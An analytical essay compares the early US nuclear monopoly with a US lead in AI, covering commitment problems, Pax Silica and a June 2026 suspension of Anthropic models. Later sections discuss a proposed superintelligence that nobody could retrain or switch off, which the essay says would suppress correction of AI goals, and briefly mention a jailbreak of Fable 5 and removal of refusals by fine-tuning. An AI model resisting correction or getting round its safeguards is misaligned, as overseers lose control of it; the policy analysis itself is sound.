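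Britain would probably have built a bomb even without the 1946 Act. In November 1945 Churchill told Parliament that he considered the decision to make bombs already agreed, and in December ministers approved a plutonium plant, eight months before Truman signed the Act. The Act made the work slower and more expensive, and gave ministers another reason to doubt American promises.

Britain built its own bomb to balance against the Soviet Union and to hedge against American withdrawal, not to check American power. It let American bombers use its airfields from 1948, and Bevin did as much as anyone to bring about NATO in 1949. The British Academy finds almost no trace in British policy of the idea that a great nation should ultimately trust no one else.

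Britain also had leverage through the uranium supply, but it gained little from it. By the end of the war an Anglo-American agency controlled about 97 percent of the world's known uranium, much of it from a mine in the Belgian Congo in which British investors had a large stake. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally. Arneson recounts that Britain accumulated far more than it could use while the American programme ran short, so in November 1947 the United States decided to reopen talks.

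Under the agreement of January 1948, the United States got most of the ore, and the Quebec Agreement lapsed along with Britain's veto. In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, but American officials interpreted those areas narrowly because of the 1946 Act. Britain accepted these poor terms because it needed American money more than the United States needed uranium. It had already spent most of a $3.75 billion American loan and was hoping for Marshall aid. Dependence on American protection could similarly weaken the holders of AI chokepoints.

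### Western Europe asks for protection

Lundestad (1986), in *Empire by Invitation?*, argues that American influence expanded more than Soviet influence in the first years after the war, and that Western European governments largely asked for it. In March 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence pact, partly to show Congress that they would help to defend themselves. They then pressed the United States to back them. Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949. Lundestad tentatively finds that public opinion often supported these invitations. There were important exceptions, such as the French Communist Party, which had won more than a quarter of the vote in 1946.

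These governments feared the Soviet army more than they feared the United States, as Walt would expect, even though the United States was the richest country in the world and the only one with atomic bombs. States therefore do not always combine against the strongest. But it is hard to say how much the bomb attracted these governments, because they were poor and frightened and would have had good reasons to seek American help without it. The United States produced about half of the world's industrial output and gave Western Europe some $13 billion in Marshall aid. By Lundestad's account, the American "empire" lasted about thirty years, far longer than the nuclear monopoly. A state that led only in AI would have less to offer its allies than the United States had.

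France accepted American protection but later decided not to rely on it. French governments worked towards a bomb from the mid-1950s, and became more determined after the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure forced Britain and France to abandon an invasion of Egypt. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, worried less about American strength than about whether the United States would take risks for France. He doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris, and his doubts grew as the Soviet Union became able to strike American cities. France tested a bomb in February 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, although it stayed in the alliance.

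### Why the monopoly brought so little power

The United States had very few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly, according to annual totals in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports an estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs.

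| Year | American bombs | Share of the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 1946 | 9 | 2% |
| 1947 | 13 | 3% |
| 1948 | 50 | 13% |
| 1949 | 170 | 43% |
| 1950 | 299 | 75% |
| 1951 | 438 | 110% |

The United States therefore reached 400 about two years after its monopoly ended. Secrecy hid this weakness even from American leaders. Truman was visibly shocked in April 1947 when officials told him how small the stockpile was. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012), it consisted of 13 bombs, none assembled, and few people knew how to assemble them.

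Bombers were also scarce. In May 1946 only the 509th Composite Group, which had attacked Hiroshima and Nagasaki, could deliver atomic bombs. Jacob Battle puts the number of aircraft able to carry them at 22 in 1947. At the end of that year only two of Strategic Air Command's eleven bomber groups were ready for operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SAC's Half Century*. By January 1949 the command had more than 120 aircraft that could carry atomic bombs, so the threat became much more serious in the last months of the monopoly.

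Officers disagreed about what the bombs could achieve. In a test at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, a crew that had practiced for months dropped one in perfect weather and missed the target ship by nearly half a mile. The ship stayed afloat, though five others sank. The official committee on the tests still concluded that atomic bombs, used in large numbers, could destroy a country's economy and society. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon gave a more cautious estimate. It expected a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But it did not expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to keep Soviet troops out of Western Europe.

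Those troops were Stalin's best deterrent against an American nuclear attack. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after the war, and its planners expected the Soviet army to reach the Atlantic coast quickly in a new one. They probably overestimated it, since many Soviet divisions were badly under strength. Still, an American president who attacked the Soviet Union could expect to lose the allies he was trying to protect.

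The American nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin, though it may have kept the crisis from becoming a war. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the land routes to the western half of the city. Truman supplied it by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union did not shoot down the transport planes, and it lifted the blockade in May 1949.

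A few Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Truman never accepted this view, and in September 1950 he told Americans that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Moral objections clearly mattered to him, but he also lacked the means to win such a war quickly. Burdette and colleagues expect that a state might attack to keep a monopoly on AGI. Truman's restraint is some evidence against this, but it is weak evidence about a leading state that could disarm its rivals easily.

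### The partnership of 1958

Britain hoped that its first successful nuclear test, in October 1952, would persuade the Americans to share their secrets again. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times more powerful, which made the British achievement look out of date. Britain was also slow to produce bombs. Its military had wanted 200 by 1957, but it had only ten in 1955. The United States then agreed to supply the Royal Air Force with American bombs, which stayed in American custody. Britain could use these weapons but could not count on keeping them, and a subscriber to an AI model is in a similar position.

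The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 alarmed Americans about their lead, and in November Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress amended the law in 1958 to let the President share weapon designs with an ally that had already made substantial progress alone, a condition only Britain met. On 3 July the two governments signed a new agreement, which Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, called "the Great Prize".

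By 1958, keeping nuclear secrets from Britain no longer protected an American monopoly. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, compiled by an Indian disarmament coalition, gives the Soviet Union 869 warheads that year and Britain 22. Britain also had designs worth comparing with American ones, and the United States had come to rely on British bases. Sputnik and the British hydrogen bomb came only weeks apart, so nobody can say which did more to change American minds. But Britain gained little by reaching a stage that the United States had already passed. Middle powers that hope to win access by building their own AI model may likewise get no better terms if that model is well short of the frontier.

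### How far the comparison with AI goes

The American nuclear monopoly resembles an American lead in AI in several ways, though the differences are at least as important. Fear of spies made it harder to share the technology with allies, and Congress could undo what a president had promised. An excluded ally tried to build its own bomb without leaving the alliance.

| | Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | AI in 2026 |
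|---|---|---|
| Who controls it in the leading state | The government, which owned the plants and the bomb material | Private companies, subject to government restrictions |
| Commercial use | Almost none | Most of its use |
| How far behind the nearest rival was | Four years | About seven months on average |
| What the leader needs from abroad | Uranium | Advanced chips, memory and the machines that make chips |
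| What a partner loses if the leader cuts it off | Help with its own programme | Services that its companies and public agencies already use |

No American company lost customers when Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, so no industry lobbied against the Act. AI companies could lose many foreign customers, though this did not prevent the suspension of June 2026. Losing access would also hurt a partner much sooner today, since Britain lost only help with a bomb it did not yet have.

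The United States' dependence on foreign suppliers should give its partners more influence than Britain had. The United States found so much uranium at home that by 1960 it was the largest producer in the West. Dutch lithography machines are manufactured, so it could not replace them through exploration.

Rivals can copy AI faster than they could copy the bomb, so a long monopoly is less likely than in 1945, but a short one could be more dangerous. After its first test, the United States needed about six years and huge plants to build 400 bombs. A company that trained a decisive AI model could run thousands of copies within days on chips it already had.

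## Can a leading state make a believable promise not to dominate?

Britain contributed its atomic research during the war and expected its reward afterwards, when the United States no longer needed its help. An AI leader's partners would be in the same position. They would supply chips, money and support while the race was still undecided. In return, the leader would promise to give them access to its AI and respect their independence later, when it might be far stronger than they were. Even if the leader made this promise sincerely, nobody could make it keep its word once it no longer needed its partners, and they would know this from the start. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

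### Why a growing lead weakens a promise

Suppose that the leader would gain 5 by breaking a promise to its partners, but lose 20 in cooperation and reputation. Breaking the promise would leave it 15 worse off, so it keeps its word. Then its lead grows until it could gain 50 by dominating the partners. If it would still lose 20, breaking the promise would leave it 30 better off, although its character hasn't changed. In practice the loss would probably shrink as well. A leader that could make its own lithography machines would lose little if the Dutch stopped selling them. If the total loss fell to 4, even the original gain of 5 would be enough to tempt it.

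Partners that foresee this will discount the promise. A partner that would lose 10 by helping and is promised a reward of 30 should help only if it sees more than a one in three chance of receiving the reward. A leader that nobody trusts therefore loses help that it could easily have rewarded.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how the same difficulty can cause a war between rivals. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is always some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. Powell finds that two states may still fight even if each knows the other's strength and aims perfectly, because the one that is growing stronger cannot commit to honoring that division later.

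Suppose two rivals are dividing something that yields 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. The rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now would give the declining state 48 a year on average (60 percent of 80). Next year the rising state's chance will jump to 80 percent. It could then expect 64 a year from fighting, so it would reject any deal that gave it less, and the declining state would get at most 36. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it should attack now, even if its rival offers it the whole 100 for the first year. If the rising state's chance rose only to 50 percent, it could insist on only 40, and the declining state would prefer peace because it could keep 60.

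In general, if war destroys a fraction *d* of what two states are dividing and the chance of winning shifts by Δ, patient states fight when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. In this example, the threshold is a shift of 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. This helps explain why nuclear-armed rivals might tolerate large shifts in power without fighting, and why a technology that greatly reduced one side's losses from war would be so dangerous.

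Allies are unlikely to attack the leader, but Powell also discusses a case closer to theirs, in which states bargain over something that is also a source of power, such as the Golan Heights. In a model by James Fearon, if each concession shifts power only slightly, the weaker state never fights. It keeps conceding, each time just little enough that resisting isn't worthwhile. Selling chips or lithography machines to the leader is this kind of concession, because it strengthens a state that the seller will have to bargain with again. A lead that grew gradually could therefore be peaceful and still leave the partners with very little.

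### Ikenberry's answer

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) argues that a leading state can make its promises believable by building institutions. A state that has just won a great war can use its new power to dominate the others, abandon them, or create a lasting order that they accept. Weaker states will accept such an order only if they believe the leader will neither dominate nor abandon them. Ikenberry thinks the leader can persuade them by joining them in alliances and organisations that limit how it uses its power and give them regular opportunities to influence it. In return, they accept rules that suit the leader.

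Ikenberry compares strong institutions between states to a constitution. A party can accept losing an election if the constitution prevents the winner from using its victory to stay in power for good. Strong institutions would similarly limit what a state could do with a temporary advantage.

Leading states tried to make this promise believable after 1815, 1919 and 1945, with increasingly ambitious plans. A general security guarantee failed after 1815 mainly because the states involved could not make binding commitments. Russian policy, for example, depended on the eccentric personal views of Tsar Alexander. Democracies have an advantage because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their politicians. If Ikenberry is right, a China that led in AI would find it harder to reassure its partners than the United States would.

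Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. Ikenberry acknowledges that the United States tried to commit the others while committing itself as little as possible. He also acknowledges that fear of the Soviet Union makes it hard to tell how much the institutions themselves contributed. His best evidence therefore comes from after the Cold War, when NATO survived although it no longer had an obvious purpose.

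Ikenberry adds that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would exploit their weakness. This case is especially relevant to AI because it suggests that institutions can reassure an adversary. But the Soviet Union was also in deep economic trouble and had few alternatives. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. Russian leaders have complained ever since that Western officials promised in 1990 not to expand the alliance, though no treaty contained such a promise.

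### Whether the builder can leave

A state strong enough to build an institution is usually strong enough to leave or ignore it. Glaser (2019) argues in *A Flawed Framework* that no powerful state can effectively restrain its own use of force when the stakes are high enough. He thinks the members' shared fear of the Soviet Union is enough to explain NATO's cohesion during the Cold War, without Ikenberry's theory. Schweller (2001) praises Ikenberry's book in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* but doubts that binding institutions do much to limit a dominant state.

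The invasion of Iraq supports the sceptics, since French and German opposition did not stop it. But the United States used force against Iraq, not against the allies that objected. Institutions may restrain a leading state more when it deals with fellow members than with outsiders. Even that is uncertain, since President Trump refused to rule out force over Greenland, which belongs to a NATO member.

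A state can find it easy to leave international organisations. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 of them, including 31 UN bodies, with a single memorandum, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). He had already begun withdrawing the country from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. But Romero and Patrick (2026), in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*, find that his record varies a good deal between institutions and that he does not simply reject them all.

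In a February interview, *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben, 2026), Ikenberry thought that the order had become more likely to collapse, but that its institutions were "very hard to kill". For example, formally leaving NATO requires an act of Congress, though a president can undermine it without one. He expected mistrust to last beyond Trump's term, because other governments now know that voters can return such a president to office. To restore trust, he said, Congress would have to limit what presidents can do by executive order.

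Institutions seem to increase what a leading state loses by breaking its promises, but only up to a point. If they raised that loss from 20 to 40 in the earlier illustration, they would restrain a leader that could gain 30 by breaking its promise but not one that could gain 50.

An AI leader might also have less reason to accept limits than the United States had in 1945. American economic predominance was bound to shrink as Europe and Japan recovered, so the United States had reason to accept some restraint in exchange for rules that would outlast it. An AI leader whose advantage was growing would expect better terms later, so it would be tempted to put off an agreement.

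### Proving restraint to an adversary

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They want to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely, so their analysis concerns countries such as China, not allies. They identify two difficulties that a decisive advantage would make much worse.

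Two problems make it hard for a leading state to promise believably that it won't dominate others. The first, called the power-shift problem, is that the promise has to hold in a future where the leader is vastly stronger, and penalties that look large today may be trivial by then. The second, called the type-shift problem, is that the leader's aims may change. Voters can elect a more aggressive president, or the same president may become more aggressive as domination comes within reach.

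A government can try to show its intentions through costly signals, which are actions that would hurt it too much to be worth taking if it were lying. The four kinds differ in when the government bears the loss and whether the loss depends on what it does later.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Weakness as proof of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
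| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops, which normally shows a willingness to fight | An aggressive leader would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base in another country | An aggressive leader would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back by keeping the promise | A deposit that a third party holds | The deposit might have to be enormous |

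Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive leader gains more from being believed than a restrained one does. Suppose that the leader would lose 30 in a war, and that domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. If a signal of restraint would prevent war, a restrained leader should be willing to spend up to 30 on it. An aggressive leader should be willing to spend up to 130, because it would avoid the war and then dominate. Any signal too expensive for the aggressive leader is therefore also too expensive for the restrained one, and the adversary learns nothing from seeing a leader spend the money.

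Tying hands and reducible costs can work, because the leader loses something only if it breaks its promise. In this example, a penalty of more than 100 would make even an aggressive leader keep its word, so the adversary wouldn't need to know which kind of leader it faced. But damage to the leader's reputation is unlikely to be that large a penalty on its own. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States benefited. Other states punish bad behaviour by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation.

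If the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive government, the adversary has to estimate how likely such a government is to come to power. Suppose the adversary would lose 30 from war and 200 from domination. It should stay at peace only if it thinks the chance of domination is 15 percent or less (30 divided by 200). If each American election carried a 10 percent risk of bringing in an aggressive government that then stayed, the risk would reach 19 percent after two elections, giving the adversary reason to attack even if it completely trusted the current president.

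### Why doubt about dominance helps

Those calculations assume that the leader will certainly gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest conclude that a believable promise would then be very difficult to make, though perhaps possible with great political effort and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which the adversary doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use the advantage to destroy other states.

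Suppose the adversary sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it. It then sees a 25 percent chance that the United States will be able to dominate. The risk of domination stays within the adversary's 15 percent limit even if it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would use that power (0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15). If it were certain that the United States would have the power, it could tolerate only a 15 percent chance that the United States would use it. A modest reassurance might therefore be enough, and an adversary that expects to catch up might need the promise to hold only until then.

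Patell and Guest suggest several measures that the United States could start on soon. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more control over the use of force, and close the loopholes that let presidents keep covert operations from most members of the intelligence committees. New laws would need careful drafting. One earlier bill would have required consultation only for combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and finish in a day. Such measures could also backfire, because other states might see new rules for AI weapons as a sign that the United States was about to have them.

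### Removing the ability to attack

A more ambitious approach would make domination impossible, whatever the leading state intended. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. For example, the United States could build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or AI that has them but will not use them against other states, no matter who gives the order.

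"Active shields", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, would apply the same principle to weapons by firing only in response to an attack. A simpler version would limit where a weapon could go, for example by making a missile disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace. To reassure anyone, shields would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and the United States would have to show that it had no ordinary weapons in reserve. It would also have a motive to build shields that it could secretly fool into detecting an attack.

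AI guarantees have further weaknesses. An adversary would have to verify that the systems it knew about were safe and that there were no secret ones, which might mean tracking most of the computing power in the United States. A research system that looked harmless could invent something that the armed forces could then use without the system's help. And a model that would never help attack anyone might still help build a successor that would assist in attacks.

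### What allies would need from the leader

A leading state's promises to allies are in one respect harder to make believable than its promises to adversaries, because it can break them simply by doing less. An adversary wants the leader to leave it alone, but an ally also wants the leader to defend it and keep supplying it with AI. For example, a mechanism that stopped the United States from attacking Japan would not make American companies serve Japanese customers.

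Some measures that would reassure China could alarm Japan. If Congress had to approve any use of force, or American weapons could not strike first, Japan might wonder whether help would arrive in time. In 2016, Japan and other allies reportedly lobbied against a proposed American pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

The United States also has less reason to accept limits to reassure its allies than to reassure China. It might accept real limits to avoid a nuclear war with China, but most allies would at worst withhold their chips and support, which would matter little once the AI race was over.

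Other differences make it easier to reassure allies than adversaries. Allies already share intelligence with the United States, station officers in each other's headquarters and own parts of the AI supply chain, so they could inspect more than an adversary could. American voters are also more likely to object if their government betrays an ally. Allies usually have less at stake too, so they can accept some risk of poor treatment that an adversary fearing for its survival would not.

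The type-shift problem applies in full here, because an ally that trusts one president may still fear the next. Doubt about dominance also helps here, because while the United States is unsure of winning, it expects to need its allies again and so has more reason to keep its promises to them. This gives allies another reason to negotiate early, and they should prefer guarantees that would still work under a hostile president.

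### Sovereignty in the rules for AI models

AI companies publish documents, often called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave, and then train the models to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, a principle the United States has already accepted in the UN Charter.

Anyone could check whether the published document contained the rule, and foreign researchers could test the models that companies sell, but no foreigner could test a secret military version in the same way. Anyone who controls a model's parameters can also remove its refusals with a little extra training, so a model that passed inspection might behave differently a month later.

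Patell and Guest accept that the rule would be a signal rather than a guarantee, because current training methods sometimes fail and users can often get round a model's restrictions. To make the rule harder to remove, they would require a public process for any change, audits whenever somebody lifted it, and strict limits on who could use an unrestricted version. These procedures would bind only a government that chose to follow them. Davidson notes in the plan Forethought published that the US government threatened Anthropic when the company refused to let its models be used for legal mass surveillance. A company's rule about sovereignty might come under the same pressure in a crisis.

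### AI that refuses to crush other states

If their other leverage fails, Davidson wants middle powers to demand a superintelligence that would refuse to crush them. It could enrich the United States without limit but would never attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Those countries' citizens might also become very rich, although their governments would matter much less.

Davidson argues optimistically that the United States would give up little by promising not to dominate, because conquering its allies isn't an important American goal. In exchange, other countries would cooperate economically and would not attack American data centres or threaten nuclear war.

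Davidson also gives the pessimistic argument that the promise would be binding only if the United States had no way to escape it. The country would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one, pass new laws or bomb the data centres where it ran. The US government would in effect hand military and political power to the AI permanently. Davidson concedes that this means an "insane degree" of irrevocable hand-off and might be deeply unpopular.

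Verification would be just as demanding. Even inspectors who had watched the whole training run would have to work out whether Americans, helped by other AI systems, could overpower the one that refused. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

An AI that nobody can change is also dangerous if its designers make a mistake. Patell and Guest imagine that each system might refuse to help build a successor unless the successor kept the same guarantee. They warn that this would suppress the ability to correct an AI's goals, which many researchers consider essential for safety. They also warn that someone could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent. An ally that demanded such a system would protect itself against American domination but increase the risk that everyone lost control of AI.

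The word "crush" would also need a definition. A missile attack would clearly count, but cutting off a country's access to AI and thereby closing its banks might not. Davidson mentions a variant that would cover this case, in which the superintelligence guarantees middle powers equal access to frontier AI. An AI that enforced access would need even more power over the American government than one that only refused to attack.

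Davidson expects at most a gradual hand-over, with no clear point after which people could no longer take back control. The promise would be incomplete until that point. Davidson advises middle powers to start making modest demands now, because their leverage will shrink. They could ask to see the specifications of the models the US government uses, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

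### Switches in partners' hands

Partners could instead be able to punish the leader if it broke its promise. Davidson proposes giving them kill switches, which they could use to destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access to AI. The idea is credited to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A related idea is to put data centres where they would be easy to attack, such as in space.

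Patell and Guest describe a milder arrangement. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and would use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement is a reducible cost. It also solves a problem with ordinary deposits, where the leader could wait until it got its money back and then attack. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States would be using them all the time.

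In the earlier illustration, a leader that would gain 50 and lose 20 by breaking its promise must stand to lose at least another 30. If its computing power is worth 200 to it, partners would have to hold slightly more than 15 percent of it as collateral. Suppose better AI then doubles both the gain and the value of the chips. The leader would have to stand to lose another 80 out of 400, so the partners' share would need to rise only to about 20 percent. A fixed cash deposit of 30 would cover less than half of that 80. Chips therefore make better collateral than money, because their value is likely to rise along with the temptation to break the promise.

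A host can easily verify that the chips are in its territory and that it can cut their power. A switch on American soil would be much harder to trust, because engineers could bypass it and the holder could not fully test it without shutting down the data centre. In either case, the United States could make the existing data centres unimportant by building new ones elsewhere. It could also seize the chips by force. Patell and Guest think this would be difficult if the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of trouble, because the United States would have to strike the host at the same time as its main target.

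They also describe automatic versions, in which a first strike by the United States would cut power to its own military data centres. The nearest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. The sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A penalty that is automatic only by law still needs states to enforce it. One built into machinery might not, but a false alarm or a hacker could set it off.

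A partner's threat to use the switch has its own commitment problem, because a partner that destroyed the chips would end any hope of regaining access and might lose American military protection. A government that had lost its AI for a week during a trade dispute would probably negotiate instead. The threat is more believable if the leading state attempts outright domination, because the partner would then have little left to lose.

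Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to give up this much sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should. Davidson likewise expects kill switches to become possible only after governments have fully understood what advanced AI means for their security. Ordinary data centres in partner countries are more realistic. They would give a host country some of the same power if it kept legal and physical control of the site. The host would have to settle those terms before the chips arrived.

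## How partners acted when the United States offered and withdrew AI access

Between December 2025 and December 2026, the United States invited other governments into an AI partnership, cut off foreign access to two of its best models, restored access 19 days later, and then asked its partners for a closer commitment. These events test the predictions described earlier. If states combine against a leader, partners should have left or started a joint project of their own after the cut-off. If they fear China or Russia more, or want what the United States sells, they should have stayed. If they hedge, they should have stayed and put more money into alternatives.

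### What Pax Silica offered

The US State Department runs the partnership, which is called Pax Silica. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, counts seven signatories at the launch in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026.

| When they signed | Who |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
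| January and February 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates, India |
| March to May 2026 | Sweden, Finland, the Philippines, Norway |
| Late June 2026 | European Union, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Portugal, Kazakhstan and several Latin American countries, including Argentina and Panama |
| July 2026 | Italy |

Pax Silica's founding declaration, reprinted in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, encourages cooperation in areas including minerals, energy, chips and "frontier foundation models". Signatories want data centres and networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern", which in practice mainly means China, and they intend to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology. On access to AI, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", but the declaration doesn't define a trusted partner or provide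 any remedy if access stops.

*Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, describes the declaration mainly as a signal, because it is not binding and contains no new policy on chips. The practical measures were export controls, subsidies and mining agreements that the United States already had.

Pax Silica has little funding so far. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo passing through Panama, and asks how governments will finance and monitor them. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written after the June summit, Bean found few tangible results, one of which was a training scheme with Stanford University. Bean still considers Pax Silica the best available way to pursue American technology policy abroad, but warns that it will fail if partners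 see no clear benefits.

Many governments nevertheless wanted to join the initiative. Politicians in India complained when the first group left their country out, and India signed two months later. Kazakhstan and Paraguay had no advanced chip industry to protect and could hope for investment, so they are good examples of what Schweller describes as states that join for gain. Canada and Taiwan attended the first summit as guests but did not sign. Bean notes that critics fault the initiative for excluding Canada and Mexico.

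Joining Pax Silica could provoke opposition at home. The Philippines, which signed in April, plans a 4,000-acre industrial zone for chips and AI. In May the head of the Philippine agency in charge said that the United States had asked for American law to apply in the zone and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippines had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. Farmers' and environmental groups opposed the zone, and progressive groups held large protests against Pax Silica in November.

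### Europe decides before the crisis

European institutions took longer to join, partly because they regulate AI more strictly than the United States does. Helberg spoke of "real material policy and philosophical differences" with the EU, according to Science Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. Julia Hess, a researcher at the Berlin think tank Interface, thought the United States was pressing the EU to relax its rules to qualify.

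On 27 March the representatives of EU governments failed to authorise the European Commission to negotiate on Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* named France as the state that would have voted against. France replied that it was not alone and that seven other members had also asked for more clarity (Agence Europe, *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors*, 2026). *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that France portrayed the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour because they wanted the EU to present a united front towards the United States.

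The Commission then obtained assurances from the State Department that the declaration would not legally bind the EU or affect the EU's own rules on exports and foreign investment. The Commission also planned to seek confirmation that the EU could keep buying advanced chips without export restrictions, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. It regarded an EU–US trade statement of August 2025 as guaranteeing this. In that statement, the EU also said it would buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, 160 times the size of the proposed Pax Silica fund.

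EU ambassadors approved membership in Pax Silica on 3 June without discussion. That day the Commission also proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package, which included measures to increase demand for European chips and to keep the most sensitive government cloud services in Europe. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that supporters thought the EU could best protect its independence by helping to shape the rules from inside, since it could not make enough advanced chips itself. Critics thought it was giving up that independence for a place in an American-led group. The combination also fits hedging, because the EU moved closer to the United States while proposing to depend on it less.

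### The suspension of June 2026

In early June the United States still seemed to be opening up access. In April, Anthropic had released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a small group of organisations. On 2 June it said it would add about 150 more in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Canada's government gained access that month. Japan's government and some Japanese financial institutions did too, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).

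These partners didn't have to belong to Pax Silica. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, repeated a Financial Times list of eleven other countries that would reportedly get Mythos. Only four of them (India, Japan, South Korea and Sweden) had signed the Pax Silica declaration by then. France, Spain and Switzerland were among those that hadn't. The list reportedly also included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

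On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most help with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted organisations. On 10 June somebody published a claimed "jailbreak" (a way round the safeguards) of Fable 5 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It used export control powers to bar every foreign national from both models, whether in Tokyo or California, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort the users of a shared online service by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. Chow calls the order the first export control to target specific AI models.

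Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which mostly consisted of asking Fable 5 to read specific code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The company argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if the same standard applied to everyone, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

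Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the danger, but there is some support for its account. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a newspaper report that some officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. The government cited the risk that hostile states or criminals would get round the safeguards. Helberg later said that a careful approach to releases was meant to keep "friends and partners around the world" from being attacked. Partners might have found this more convincing if the order had distinguished them from adversaries, but it treated Japanese and Chinese officials alike.

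### How access came back

Access returned in stages, starting with American organizations. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign governments did not get this priority, even those that had received an earlier version of Mythos weeks before.

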